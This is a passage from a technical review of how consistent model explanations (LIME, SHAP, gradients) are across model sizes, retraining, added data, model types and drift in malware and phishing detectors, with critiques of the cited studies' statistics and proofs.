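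Differing verdicts probably also lowered the scores, since Rai and colleagues describe averages over whole test sets and don't mention excluding inputs on which the models disagree. On inference, the 70B model is wrong on 8.9% of inputs and the 7B model on 14.5%, so their verdicts differ on between 5.6% and 23.4% of inputs. Even if they differed on 23.4% and the explanations for those inputs had nothing in common, the average on the rest would be 0.25 for LIME and 0.45 for SHAP, so differing verdicts can't fully account for the low scores.

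The gap in accuracy on inference, from 85.5% to 91.1%, means the larger model must treat at least some inputs differently. But the 13B and 7B models are almost equally accurate on paraphrase (89.1% and 89.0%), and their SHAP score is still only 0.317.

To fit all three models on one graphics processor, Rai and colleagues used QLoRA, which stores the pretrained weights at 4 bits each and trains a small set of added weights. All three sizes went through the same procedure, so it does not favour any one of them. Rounding the weights to 4 bits may still have changed each model's explanations differently, and measuring that effect would require a comparison with unrounded models.

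Some verdicts also have no unique explanation. In one paraphrase example, the first question is about crying over small things and the second is about excavation hazards. All three models correctly answer that the questions differ, but LIME highlights different words for each model. Almost any words from the two questions would support that answer, so LIME might highlight different words even for two equally good copies of one model.

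### Retraining baselines from other text classifiers

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, provide a rough baseline for judging the Llama-2 results. They trained each classifier twice from the same pretrained model, changing only the random starting weights of the layers on top. They compared the top quarter of tokens only for inputs that both copies labeled the same. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, similarity averaged 0.65 for SHAP and 0.56 for Integrated Gradients.

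Two random selections of a quarter of the tokens score about 0.14, compared with 0.075 by chance for the Llama-2 lists, so the figures need rescaling before comparison. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, the SHAP baseline is 0.59, and the SHAP score on inference is 0.54 for the 70B and 13B models and 0.29 for the 70B and 7B models. With this borrowed baseline and a tolerance of 0.05, SHAP would just pass the test for the change from 70B to 13B and clearly fail it for the change to 7B.

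A borrowed baseline is inconclusive because the effects of retraining depend on the task. Loncour and colleagues found that agreement between seeds differed significantly between sorting scientific abstracts by field and separating news from opinion. They suggest that the abstracts are easier because each field has its own vocabulary. Zafar and colleagues' baseline may also be too generous, because both copies of each classifier started from the same pretrained model, while the Llama-2 models of different sizes did not.

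The baseline can also change with model size. In Zafar and colleagues' tests of Integrated Gradients, retraining changed the explanations of the larger models more. Average similarity across the four datasets was 0.53 for BERT and about 0.74 for the smaller DistilBERT, and 0.40 for RoBERTa and 0.59 for its smaller version.

Zafar and colleagues also ran the control with random weights, using a copy of each classifier in which only the top layers were random. SHAP's average similarity fell from 0.65 with the retrained copy to 0.29 with the partly random one, as it should. For a method that uses only the gradient at the input, it barely changed, from 0.68 to 0.69, so that method's explanations apparently depended little on what the top layers had learned.

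Simpler models avoid the effects of training randomness. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) found that language models trained with different seeds to separate French news from opinion gave different explanations despite similar accuracy. A logistic regression on hand-designed features always reached the same solution and explanations, but was slightly less accurate. Adding features taken from the language model's explanations narrowed this accuracy gap. Training can also make a language model's explanations more consistent. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023), a method that aims at robust explanations raised the similarity of attention-based explanations between four training runs from 0.33–0.44 to 0.41–0.56.

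### A comparison that varies both size and seed

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, provide both a comparison across sizes and a retraining baseline, though their models predict the next token rather than classify. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when processing later ones. They added up the attention each part of a text receives over the whole model, removed the effect of position in the text, and computed the Spearman correlation between pairs of models.

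Profiles from models of different sizes in the same family correlated at 0.889 on average. For models of the same size with different pretraining seeds, the average was 0.821, but this includes some very small models. At 410 million parameters, the largest size with repeated runs, it was 0.900. Changing the size therefore reduced agreement little more than changing the seed, if at all, though Maiorca and colleagues caution that the two comparisons used texts of different lengths, so the levels are not directly comparable. Profiles of unrelated documents correlated at only 0.014, so the agreement does not come from a pattern common to all texts.

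This measure is much less strict than comparing top-3 lists. It covers a whole document and averages over all the predictions in it, while an analyst needs the reasons for one verdict. Heavy attention to a word also does not show that the word supports a particular label. When Maiorca and colleagues used gradients to estimate each token's influence on the predictions, the correlation between two models fell to 0.63, and to 0.48 when they multiplied the gradients by the input. These figures cover 16 models, including pairs from different families.

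Maiorca and colleagues also prove a version of implementation invariance for models that are only approximately equal. Suppose two language models give nearly the same outputs for a text, even when any one token's numerical representation changes slightly. If the outputs also vary smoothly with the input, and each prediction depends on the latest token and progressively less on more distant ones, then each token's total influence must be similar in both models. In their experiments, pairs of models with more similar outputs also agreed more on the tokens' influence.

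For a security model, this suggests checking both that two versions give the same verdict and that their scores stay close to each other when the input changes slightly. The theorem covers the total influence of each token on all predictions in a text, so it does not guarantee that the two versions' LIME or SHAP explanations of a single verdict will match.

### Whether larger models get better explanations

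Low agreement between sizes would be less worrying if explanations became more faithful as models grew. *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024) examined this with four versions of the language model DeBERTaV3, with 22, 44, 86 and 304 million parameters. The study generated LIME explanations for 100 inputs from each of three datasets, two for natural language inference (MNLI and e-SNLI) and one for multiple-choice questions (CoS-e). It measured faithfulness by comprehensiveness, here the drop in the model's probability for its answer when the words LIME marked as important were removed. For e-SNLI and CoS-e, it also measured how far the explanations overlapped with words that people had highlighted as important.

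| Measure | 22M | 44M | 86M | 304M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, MNLI | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.796 | 0.823 |
| Comprehensiveness, e-SNLI | 0.726 | 0.724 | 0.764 | 0.778 |
| Comprehensiveness, CoS-e | 0.304 | 0.316 | 0.356 | 0.391 |
| Overlap with people, e-SNLI | 0.282 | 0.259 | 0.254 | 0.256 |
| Overlap with people, CoS-e | 0.233 | 0.231 | 0.235 | 0.230 |

*Explanation Bias is a Product* reports that the study found explanations from larger models to be more faithful but no more plausible, and adds that the faithfulness metric may be unreliable. The original results support that caution. The rise in comprehensiveness from the smallest to the largest model is only one to two standard errors on MNLI and e-SNLI, and about three on CoS-e. On MNLI, the score rose from 0.81 to 0.94 for contradictions but hardly changed for the other labels. On e-SNLI, the score for contradictions fell.

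Heyen and colleagues themselves doubt whether comprehensiveness suits this task. If two sentences are unrelated, removing the most important words may leave them just as unrelated, so the probability hardly drops even if the explanation is right. The same problem arises when a model labels a file benign. A model's confidence also limits the score, because the probability can't fall by more than its starting value. A larger, more confident model can therefore score higher without giving better explanations.

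Heyen and colleagues measured the quality of explanations at each model size but did not compare explanations between sizes. The steady overlap with human highlights therefore does not show that the explanations stayed the same, because two models could each match a quarter of the words that people chose and have no words in common with each other. In the same study, LIME took 8 to 11 times as long for the largest model as for the smallest, which has about a fourteenth of the parameters.

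Even a much larger gap in size does not guarantee better explanations. *Explanation Bias is a Product* cites a 2024 study in which Zhou and colleagues compared RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) with Vicuna (13 billion). They found no clear effect of size on faithfulness or agreement with people, and the results depended strongly on the dataset and explanation method.

### Security classifiers

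A limited search found no study that compares explanations from small and large versions of the same phishing detector. The search did not cover detectors of malicious code or filters for prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a language model), so such comparisons may exist for those systems. The closest evidence from security is the experiment by Warnecke and colleagues with imitation networks of one to three layers.

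Phishing research has the tools to compare explanations from small and large models but uses them for other comparisons. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) uses SHAP to compare the words behind a model's verdict with the words behind its own written explanation. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (Sajad U P, 2025) applies LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients to a detector built on DistilBERT, which has about 66 million parameters. The system passes LIME's top words to a second language model, which writes an explanation for the user. If a larger detector produced different top words, the written explanation could change even if the verdict stayed the same.

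The only available estimates for a change between DistilBERT and BERT-Base come from Rai and colleagues' tests on ordinary sentences, where the top-3 similarity was 0.45 to 0.52 for LIME and 0.30 to 0.36 for SHAP. Emails are usually much longer than 25 words and often contain several warning signs, so a detector's explanations could vary more than they did in these tests.

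## What more training data does to agreement between models

Security models usually get new training data when they are updated, even if their size stays the same. Training two detectors on more data may make the explanations for their verdicts more similar, because both have better evidence about which features matter. Experiments on small datasets provide some support for this. However, a larger study found that linear models and decision trees often reach the same verdict for different reasons, and more data may not change that. Almost none of this evidence comes from security. The closest is a collection of spam and ordinary emails, one of 24 datasets in the larger study.

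### Many good models for one dataset

A dataset rarely singles out one best model. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film that shows four conflicting views of the same murder. The Rashomon set contains all the models that predict about as well as the best one:

$$R_\epsilon = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon \,\}.$$

Here $F$ is the collection of models under consideration, $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$, $L^*$ is the lowest error in the collection, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. If the best PDF detector is 99.6% accurate and the tolerance is 0.2 percentage points, every detector that is at least 99.4% accurate belongs to the set.

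Models in a Rashomon set, which perform about equally well on the same data, can rely on different features. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compares the ten best models for each of 81 datasets and finds that some features rank very differently from one model to the next. Noise makes the problem worse. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) cites proofs, for specific cases, that noisy data tend to produce larger Rashomon sets.

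More data can enlarge the set in absolute terms while shrinking it as a share of all possible prediction patterns. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) proves that, at a fixed tolerance, the number of acceptable patterns of yes/no predictions on $N$ records grows like $B^N$, where $B$ is at most 2 and increases with the tolerance. If $B$ is 1.5, each added record multiplies the number of acceptable patterns by 1.5 but doubles the number of possible patterns, so the acceptable share shrinks by a quarter.

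Neither count measures whether explanations agree. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. On three tabular datasets, varying the initial weights produced fewer near-best models than varying the order of the training examples. But those fewer models often disagreed more in their predictions, and their top features generally overlapped least. A small Rashomon set can therefore contain models with very different explanations.

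### Experiments with growing training sets

In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations converge as the amount of training data increases. For each of five public datasets, they compared 17 types of model and kept the best three. They trained these on subsets that started at 16 records and doubled in size. At each size they did ten runs, each leaving out a different tenth of the subset. They then computed SHAP explanations on separate test data.

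With fewer than 128 training records, explanations varied widely between runs. The table shows how the number of records correlates with agreement between runs of the same model and with agreement between each model and a "consensus" explanation. An asterisk marks results that remain statistically significant after the study's correction for multiple tests.

| Dataset | Records | Between runs | With the consensus |
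|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 18,876 | 0.89* | 0.77* |
| Framingham (heart disease) | 4,240 | 0.41 | 0.88* |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.46 | 0.86* |
| Student | 100 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

Poiret and colleagues conclude that larger datasets weaken the Rashomon effect. The results for agreement between runs are less clear, because only the COMPAS correlation remains significant after the correction. Agreement with the consensus rose significantly on three datasets, but part of that rise occurs because they defined the consensus as the average explanation of the same three models at the largest sample size. Each model's explanation will move toward that average as its training set approaches full size, even if the three models end up far apart.

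The similarity measure also ignores whether a feature counts for or against a prediction. If a feature raises the predicted risk of heart disease in one model and lowers it equally in another, the measure treats the models as agreeing. Models can agree without being accurate. On German Credit, agreement with the consensus started high, fell, and rose again as the training set grew, although the three models predicted barely better than chance.

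Dineen, Kridel and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, used larger samples but compared two explanations of the same neural network. They trained one network at each of six sample sizes, drawn from US census data. One explanation was SHAP. The other multiplied each feature's values by factors between 0 and 2 and measured how much the network's accuracy changed. The table shows how similar the two sets of feature scores were, where 1 means that every feature has the same relative importance in both.

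| Records | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

A straight line through these points explains 58% of the variation (R² = 0.58). With only six points, chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 8% of the time. Similarity also fell before it rose, and Dineen and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence that more data makes explanations more similar. With one network per size, the experiment can't separate the effect of data volume from random variation between training runs, or show whether two networks would agree with each other.

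*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) compares separately trained models and finds that they make the same prediction more often as their training sets grow. It does not measure how similar their explanations are.

These datasets are far smaller than those behind many commercial detectors, which can contain millions of files or network records. They are closer in size to the datasets in some security research, such as the largest Android dataset that Fan and colleagues used, which had about 19,000 apps. A threshold of 128 records is therefore of little practical use for malware detection. Most of these datasets also have only 7 to 30 features. Detectors have more, and the amount of data needed for stable explanations probably rises with the number of features.

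### The same verdict from different types of model

An upgrade often changes the type of model as well as the amount of data. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared explanations from five models on 24 datasets of 208 to 45,211 records. Four of the models were built from decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest), and the fifth was logistic regression, a linear model. The study compared explanations only for test records that all five models labelled the same way, about 68% on average. Each record gives ten pairs of explanations, so the study's 93,510 comparisons come from 9,351 records.

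The Spearman correlation between the two SHAP rankings was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons and below 0.3 in 18.0%. It averaged 0.676 between two tree models but only 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression, where 55.6% of comparisons fell below 0.5. If that rate holds for the whole study, comparisons between a tree model and logistic regression account for about 63% of the correlations below 0.5, although they make up only 40% of all comparisons. The rate for two tree models would then be about 22%, so models of the same type can also produce different explanations.

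The differences affected the features people would read first. In a test on census records, XGBoost and logistic regression gave 200 people the same income label, but the models' top three features differed for 99.5% of those people. XGBoost mostly relied on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on years of education, sex and age.

Part of the gap may come from using different explanation methods. The tree models were explained with TreeSHAP and logistic regression with Kernel SHAP, and the two can treat missing features differently. With LIME, which works the same way on every model, the average correlations on five datasets were 0.658 between tree models and 0.580 between tree and linear models. This 0.078 gap is less than a third of the gap under SHAP. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's local linear models, which make different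 types of model look more alike. Both explanations could be partly right.

The number of features also makes the results harder to interpret. On a text dataset with 856 word features, about 61% of comparisons had a correlation below 0.5, compared with 12% on a banknote dataset with four features. Thackshanaramana takes this as a sign that trees find combinations of features that linear models miss. But a tree model gives a score of zero to words it never uses, while logistic regression typically gives almost every word some weight. Differences among hundreds of unimportant words could therefore lower the correlation even if the models agreed on the important ones.

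A further experiment added neural networks:

| Models compared | Average correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Two neural networks agreed with each other only slightly more than a linear model agreed with a tree model. Retraining a neural detector could therefore change its explanations almost as much as switching to another type of model.

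Thackshanaramana regards a different experiment as the strongest evidence. On 20 datasets, pairs of XGBoost models that differed only in random seed had a correlation of exactly 1.000, with no variation, while XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.369. The perfect correlation is suspicious because XGBoost does not always use its seed. Caraker and colleagues found that it produces identical rankings for every seed when each tree uses all rows and columns. If the experiment used those settings, it compared each model with a copy of itself, so the retraining baseline of 1.000 is too high. When Caraker and colleagues trained XGBoost with those settings on different 80% samples of one dataset, 45 pairs of features had unstable rankings.

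### A proof that more data can't close the gap

None of these experiments varied the amount of training data. Thackshanaramana's claim that the gap persists with more data rests on a theorem about interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. In the paper's example, an outcome depends on education multiplied by experience. A linear model can only add up separate contributions, so it can't represent the product. The proof has four steps:

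1. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times its distance from the average, so the score can't depend on any other feature.
2. A tree model can learn the product, so its score for education also depends on experience.
3. As data volume grows, two tree models that give the same labels converge on the same function, and their SHAP rankings become identical.
4. The interaction keeps changing the ranking between tree and linear models on a fixed share of inputs, so the gap never disappears.

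A worked example makes the idea concrete. Suppose a person's score is education times experience, plus points for a third feature, and the three features are independent. The average person has 12 years of education and 10 of experience. The best linear approximation then gives 10 points per year of education and 12 per year of experience. For someone with 16 years of education, 14 of experience and 52 points more than average from the third feature, the SHAP scores are:

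| Feature | Model that learns the product | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 48 | 40 |
| Experience | 56 | 48 |
| Third feature | 52 | 52 |

The models score this person 156 and 140 points above average, so both would approve an application if the cut-off were 100. But experience ranks first in one explanation, while the third feature ranks first in the other. More data can't remove this difference because the linear model is already the best linear fit.

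The example also reveals a mistake in the proof. The interaction adds 16 points to this person's score, and SHAP gives eight to education and eight to experience. Their order therefore stays the same. Without the third feature, the two models would rank education and experience identically for everyone, even though the outcome depends on an interaction. The proof misses this because it treats any change in the sign of a feature's score as a change in rank. (This applies to rankings by signed score, which the study uses. Rankings by absolute size can still differ.)

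### Equal labels with unequal scores

A more basic problem with the claim that tree models converge on the same explanations is that it starts from models that give the same labels, but SHAP explains the scores behind the labels. Suppose two linear detectors look for embedded JavaScript and automatic actions, each present in half of all files. Detector A gives 2 points for JavaScript and 1 for an automatic action, and detector B does the reverse. Both label a file malicious if it has at least 1 point, so they give every possible file the same label. For a file with both features, however, A's SHAP scores are 1 for JavaScript and 0.5 for the automatic action, while B's are 0.5 and 1, so their explanations rank the features in opposite orders.

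Applying SHAP to the labels themselves, coded as 0 or 1, would not fix the proof. Any two models that assign the same labels to all inputs would then have the same SHAP scores, whatever their type, so the gap between trees and linear models would be zero.

The requirement of equal labels can also become impossible to meet. In the appendix, the label is 1 when the product of two features exceeds a threshold. The boundary between the labels is a curve, which a linear model cannot match because its boundary is a straight line. With enough data, an accurate tree model and a linear model must disagree somewhere, so the theorem covers no pairs of models. The experiments avoid this problem by comparing explanations only for decisions on which the models agree.

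### An additive function with a gap

Thackshanaramana also states that the gap is zero exactly when either the outcome is purely additive (a sum of separate terms for each feature) or the two types of model can represent the same functions. The function $x_1^2 + x_2$ is a counterexample because it is additive but its first term is curved.

Suppose both features are independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1. A flexible tree model can learn the curve, so its SHAP score for $x_1$ is $x_1^2 - 1/3$, where 1/3 is the average of $x_1^2$. The best straight line through this symmetric curve is flat, so the linear model gives $x_1$ a score of zero. Both models give $x_2$ a score equal to its value. For the input $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, the tree model's scores are about 0.48 and 0.2, while the linear model's are 0 and 0.2. Both models predict an above-average output for this input, but their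 scores differ on which feature contributed more.

If the label is whether the output is above average, the two models agree on about 87% of inputs. On about 15% of those inputs, they rank the features in opposite orders. The average Spearman correlation is therefore about 0.71, compared with 1 for two tree models that have both learned the function. This gap of 0.29 involves no interaction between features, and more data will not reduce it.

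Interactions are thus neither necessary nor always sufficient for a lasting gap. A weaker claim still holds. If one type of model can represent a pattern that another can't, more data brings each closer to its own best approximation, and those approximations may have different explanations. Changing the inputs can sometimes solve the problem. For example, the linear model could fit the function exactly if $x_1^2$ were added as a feature.

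### When more data helps models of one type

The argument that models of one type converge is stronger if their scores converge, not just their labels. Convergence of scores is plausible for tree models that estimate probabilities, as long as the trees can become more complex as the data grow. It also requires the new data to resemble the old, which new malware often does not.

Correlated features slow this process down. For a linear model trained on $n$ records, Caraker and colleagues give a lower limit on how much the difference between two features' estimated weights varies from one training sample to another:

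$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_j - \hat\beta_k) \ge \frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the outcome and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two features. The limit falls as $n$ grows, so more data can make the weights more consistent. But if the correlation rises from 0.9 to 0.99, reaching the same limit takes ten times as many records.

When features are equally important, more training data brings their weights closer together but does not make their order stable. Tiny differences still determine which feature ranks first, and these can change with every new training sample. Thackshanaramana overlooks this in the proof by assuming that rankings must converge whenever SHAP scores do.

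Exact copies are even harder because no amount of data can distinguish a detector that uses one copy from a detector that uses the other. If the PDF features count_js and count_javascript were always equal, a detector that used only the first could give every real file the same score as one that used only the second. SHAP would credit a different feature in each detector, but its conditional version would split the credit equally between the two features.

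Feature rankings are more often unstable when there are many features. In the survey of 77 datasets by Caraker and colleagues, rankings were unstable in 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 or more. An update that adds both records and features could therefore make explanations less consistent, even if the extra records alone would have helped.

### Upgrades that change the type of model

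When an upgrade changes the model type, more training data does not guarantee that the old and new models' explanations will match. How likely they are to match depends on the two types. If a company replaces a linear detector with a tree model, the explanations will probably still differ wherever the trees learn curves or interactions that the linear detector could not represent.

A change from trees to neural networks is different in theory because both can approximate almost any function if they are large enough. The argument about what each type can represent therefore predicts no permanent gap between them. Thackshanaramana nevertheless extends the theorem to neural networks, citing the average correlation of 0.509 between neural and tree models. That figure shows that agreement can be poor at the data volumes tested, but it can't show what would happen with much larger models or much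 more data.

A company can look for affected decisions before it upgrades. Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for each decision, which is the average Spearman correlation between the explanations of several models that give the same label. In a test that left out one of the five models, explanations with a score above 0.7 had an 89.2% chance of agreeing with the omitted model, compared with 34.1% for scores below 0.5. The method needs no further training if the company already has several candidate models. But the thresholds came from the same datasets as the test, so a security team would have to check them on its own files or alerts.

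## Malware detectors retrained as threats change

Security teams rarely get more training data of the same kind. While a team collects another year of files, attackers release new malware and developers change how they write ordinary software. An update therefore changes both the amount and the content of the data, so a new explanation for an old verdict may be a correct response to new evidence. Most research on this problem uses security models.

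Analysts sort malware into families, which *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) defines as groups of variants from the same code base or building tool. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured how quickly new families appear in BODMAS, a collection of timestamped Windows programs. BODMAS contains 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless programs, each described by 2,381 features, according to *Addressing malware family concept drift with triplet autoencoder* (2025). Canale trained a tree-based detector on three months of data and tested it on the next eleven. Families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The detector caught 70% to 96% of the malware from these new families, compared with 97% to 99% of the malware from known families.

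The usual measure of performance, AUC, did not reflect this change. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious program above a random harmless one, and it never fell below 0.9986. Retraining every month kept the detection rate between 96% and 99.5%, so a company has good reason to update its detector even when the AUC is high.

Even at the 18% peak, 82% of the month's malware came from known families. Explanations for those files should mostly stay the same after an update, while explanations for the new families may have to change. A test for scale independence should therefore report the two groups separately. The time between updates also matters. *EMBER2024* (2025), a benchmark for malware detectors, reports that its tree-based detectors performed well through several weeks of drift but did worse on 75 families absent from their training data.

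### Features that change their meaning

The reasons for a detector's verdicts can change even when its list of features stays the same. In *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022), Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues trained a linear detector on Android apps from 2014 and measured how the share of malware containing each feature changed from month to month. The detector treated the address www.google.com as evidence that an app was harmless, with a weight of −0.44, but the share of malware containing that address was rising by about five percentage points a month. It treated a request to be notified when another app is installed as evidence of malware, with a weight of 0.70, but the share of malware making that request was falling by about three points a month. A detector retrained on newer apps should rely less on both features, and its explanations should show this.

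About 100 features caused most of the decline in detection. Angioni and colleagues then trained a second detector with strict limits on the weights of those features. The original detector caught 76% of malware at first but only 29% by the sixteenth month, while the second started below 70% and mostly stayed between 50% and 60%. The second detector's explanations would probably need to change less with each update because it relies less on features whose meaning is shifting, but the researchers did not measure this.

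Malware families change as well. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) covers about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. From 2014 to 2024, between 15% and 48% of each year's named malware families were new to the collection. Only ten families appeared in every year up to 2024. Six of those kept fairly similar features throughout, but others, such as fakeapp, changed considerably around 2017 and 2018, so an old explanation can go out of date even for a known family.

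### Monthly explanations in LAMDA

Haque and colleagues also used their collection to track explanations over time. They explained a neural network's decisions with Kernel SHAP, using 100 apps from each month and another 100 as background. They took the 100 most important features for each month and compared consecutive months' lists by Jaccard distance (1 minus Jaccard similarity). The distance was close to 0.9 for most of the period but dropped sharply around September 2017.

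A distance of 0.9 means that two lists of 100 features share only about 18. Two random lists drawn from the dataset's 4,561 features would share about two, so the overlap between the monthly lists is small but greater than chance.

The results were steadier on API Graph, an older Android dataset that covers 2012 to 2018. The distances gradually fell over time, and with lists of 1,000 features they mostly stayed below 0.3. Haque and colleagues conclude that LAMDA contains much stronger drift, and other measurements support this. For example, a tree-based detector trained on LAMDA's first two years had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed malware and false alarms, where 100 is perfect) of 97 on apps from the same period and 47 on apps from 2018 onwards. The equivalent drop on API Graph was from 86 to 68.

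The longer lists are weaker evidence because they overlap more by chance. If a detector had 1,200 features, two random lists of 1,000 features would have a distance of about 0.29. With LAMDA's 4,561 features, the distance would be about 0.88. Part of the difference between the datasets could therefore come from the size of their feature sets.

### Whether the detector changed or only the apps

Haque and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the network each month or explained new apps with the same network throughout, and the two designs would support different conclusions.

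If the network stayed fixed, the distances show that it used different features for one month's apps than for the next month's, which is unsurprising when the apps are different. They don't measure any effect of retraining. If a new network was trained each month, the distances combine the effects of new training data, new random choices in training and new apps.

Some hints point to retraining, but they don't settle the question. Haque and colleagues list it among the possible causes of explanation drift. They also say the changes happened "despite stable classification performance", which doesn't fit a network that had not been retrained since 2014. In their own tests, such a network missed 64% of the malware from 2018 onwards.

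Under either reading, the experiment does not measure cross-scale agreement as defined earlier, because it never explains the same app twice. The background apps also come from each month, so SHAP's reference point may change from month to month. The mix of verdicts may change too, because malware makes up 51% of the apps from 2013 but under 2% of those from 2024. If the 100 apps were a random sample, almost all the later explanations would be for harmless apps.

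Two more measurements would make the results much easier to interpret. The first is a noise floor, which is the distance between two separate samples of 100 apps from the same month, explained with the same network. If that distance were 0.85, a distance of 0.9 between months would mean little. The second is to explain the same apps with each month's network, using the same background each time, so that only the network changes.

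### Four copies of a domain-name classifier

*False Sense of Security* (Drichel and Meyer, 2023) did explain the same inputs with several models, but for a different kind of detector. Some malware finds its operator's server by generating thousands of domain names and trying them one by one. Defenders would have to block every name, because the operator needs to register only one. The detectors in the study are neural networks that recognise these names and identify the algorithm that produced them.

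They argue that explanations for existing classes should stay similar after an update, such as one that adds a new malware family, because changed explanations "would confuse rather than help the analyst". To test this, they split their training data into quarters and trained four networks, leaving out a different quarter each time. They then used 20 explanation methods to score every character in a separate set of domain names, and calculated the standard deviation of each character's score across the four networks.

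The table gives the average of those deviations for four of the methods. The last two columns give the average confidence that remained after removing the highest-scoring characters or replacing them with blanks. A lower number in these columns means the method found characters the network needed.

| Method | Variation between networks | Confidence left, removed | Confidence left, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
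| Deep Taylor | 0.081 | 0.131 | 0.303 |
| LRP (z-plus rule) | 0.104 | 0.156 | 0.228 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.182 | 0.128 | 0.259 |
| Gradient | 0.282 | 0.165 | 0.285 |

Deep Taylor and this version of LRP, which work in similar ways, varied least. Both still seem to depend on the network, since they picked out characters that mattered, though Deep Taylor did so less well when blanks replaced the characters. Drichel and Meyer advise caution because the results depend on what the networks happened to learn.

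The four networks are the same size and were trained on equal amounts of data, and any two share two thirds of their training data. The experiment is therefore close to a retraining baseline for a security model. It does not test the update that Drichel and Meyer describe, because no network learned a family that the others lacked.

In another experiment, closer to that update, they trained networks without any domains from Mirai, a well-known family whose domains end in .online, .support or .tech. The networks then labelled all of Mirai's .online and .tech domains malicious and all of its .support domains benign. Without Mirai, the training data had no .support domains, and the networks tended to treat unfamiliar endings as harmless. Adding Mirai back would make .support a sign of a malicious domain, and an explanation method that failed to show this change would be wrong.

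Retraining can also stop a detector from relying on a misleading feature. Drichel and Meyer added "www." to the front of malicious domains that the networks had caught, and the networks then classified 74% of them as benign. The prefix was more common among the benign training examples, so the networks had learned to associate it with benign domains. Fixing this should change the explanations, as with the word "Posting" in the classifier of posts about religion.

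### Telling two models apart by their explanations

Outside security, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed another way to measure how much retraining changes explanations. They trained models with identical designs on the same data, varying only settings such as the random seed or the order of the examples. Then they trained a simple classifier to look at an explanation and guess which of two models it came from. If the classifier can only guess at random, the explanations are consistent. With $M_{(a,b)}$ as its accuracy for models $a$ and $b$, and $\alpha$ as the number of pairs, consistency is

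$$K = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{(a,b)} 2\,\bigl|M_{(a,b)} - 0.5\bigr|.$$

An accuracy of 50% gives a consistency of 1, an accuracy of 75% gives 0.5, and an accuracy of 100% gives 0.

With SHAP explanations, support vector machines that recognise handwritten digits scored 0.94. ResNet18, a neural network, was more accurate on the same task but scored 0. DenseNet-121, a neural network that detects fluid in chest X-rays, scored 0.33. Watson and colleagues attribute the neural networks' lower scores to the randomness in how they learn.

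The measure can be too strict. Suppose two malware detectors always list the same top ten features in the same order, but one gives an unimportant eleventh feature a score of exactly 0 and the other gives it 0.001. A classifier could use that difference to tell the detectors apart every time, so the consistency would be 0, even though an analyst would see no difference.

The consistency score can also miss complete disagreement. Suppose detector A's explanations point to JavaScript for half of a set of malicious files and to automatic actions for the other half, while detector B's point to the other feature for every file. Both detectors produce the same mix of explanations overall, and the classifier has no information about which explanations belong to the same file, so it can do no better than chance and the consistency is 1. For security, Jaccard similarity or Spearman correlation between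 the two detectors' explanations of each file is safer.

### Measuring drift without a detector

All of these measurements compare the outputs of models, so they cannot show whether a change in the explanations was justified without a separate record of how the threats changed. Angioni and colleagues found unstable features by multiplying each feature's weight by its trend, but this product cannot serve as that record because the weights come from a particular detector. If retraining halved the weight of the Google address, the address's instability score would halve too, even if the trend in malware stayed the same.

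Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, use only the data and its labels. For each feature $j$, they calculate $\mathrm{AUC}_j$, the chance that a random malicious file has a higher value than a random harmless one, counting ties as half. They then give the feature an indicator:

$$a_j = \begin{cases} \operatorname{sgn}(2\,\mathrm{AUC}_j - 1) & \text{if } p_j < 0.05,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

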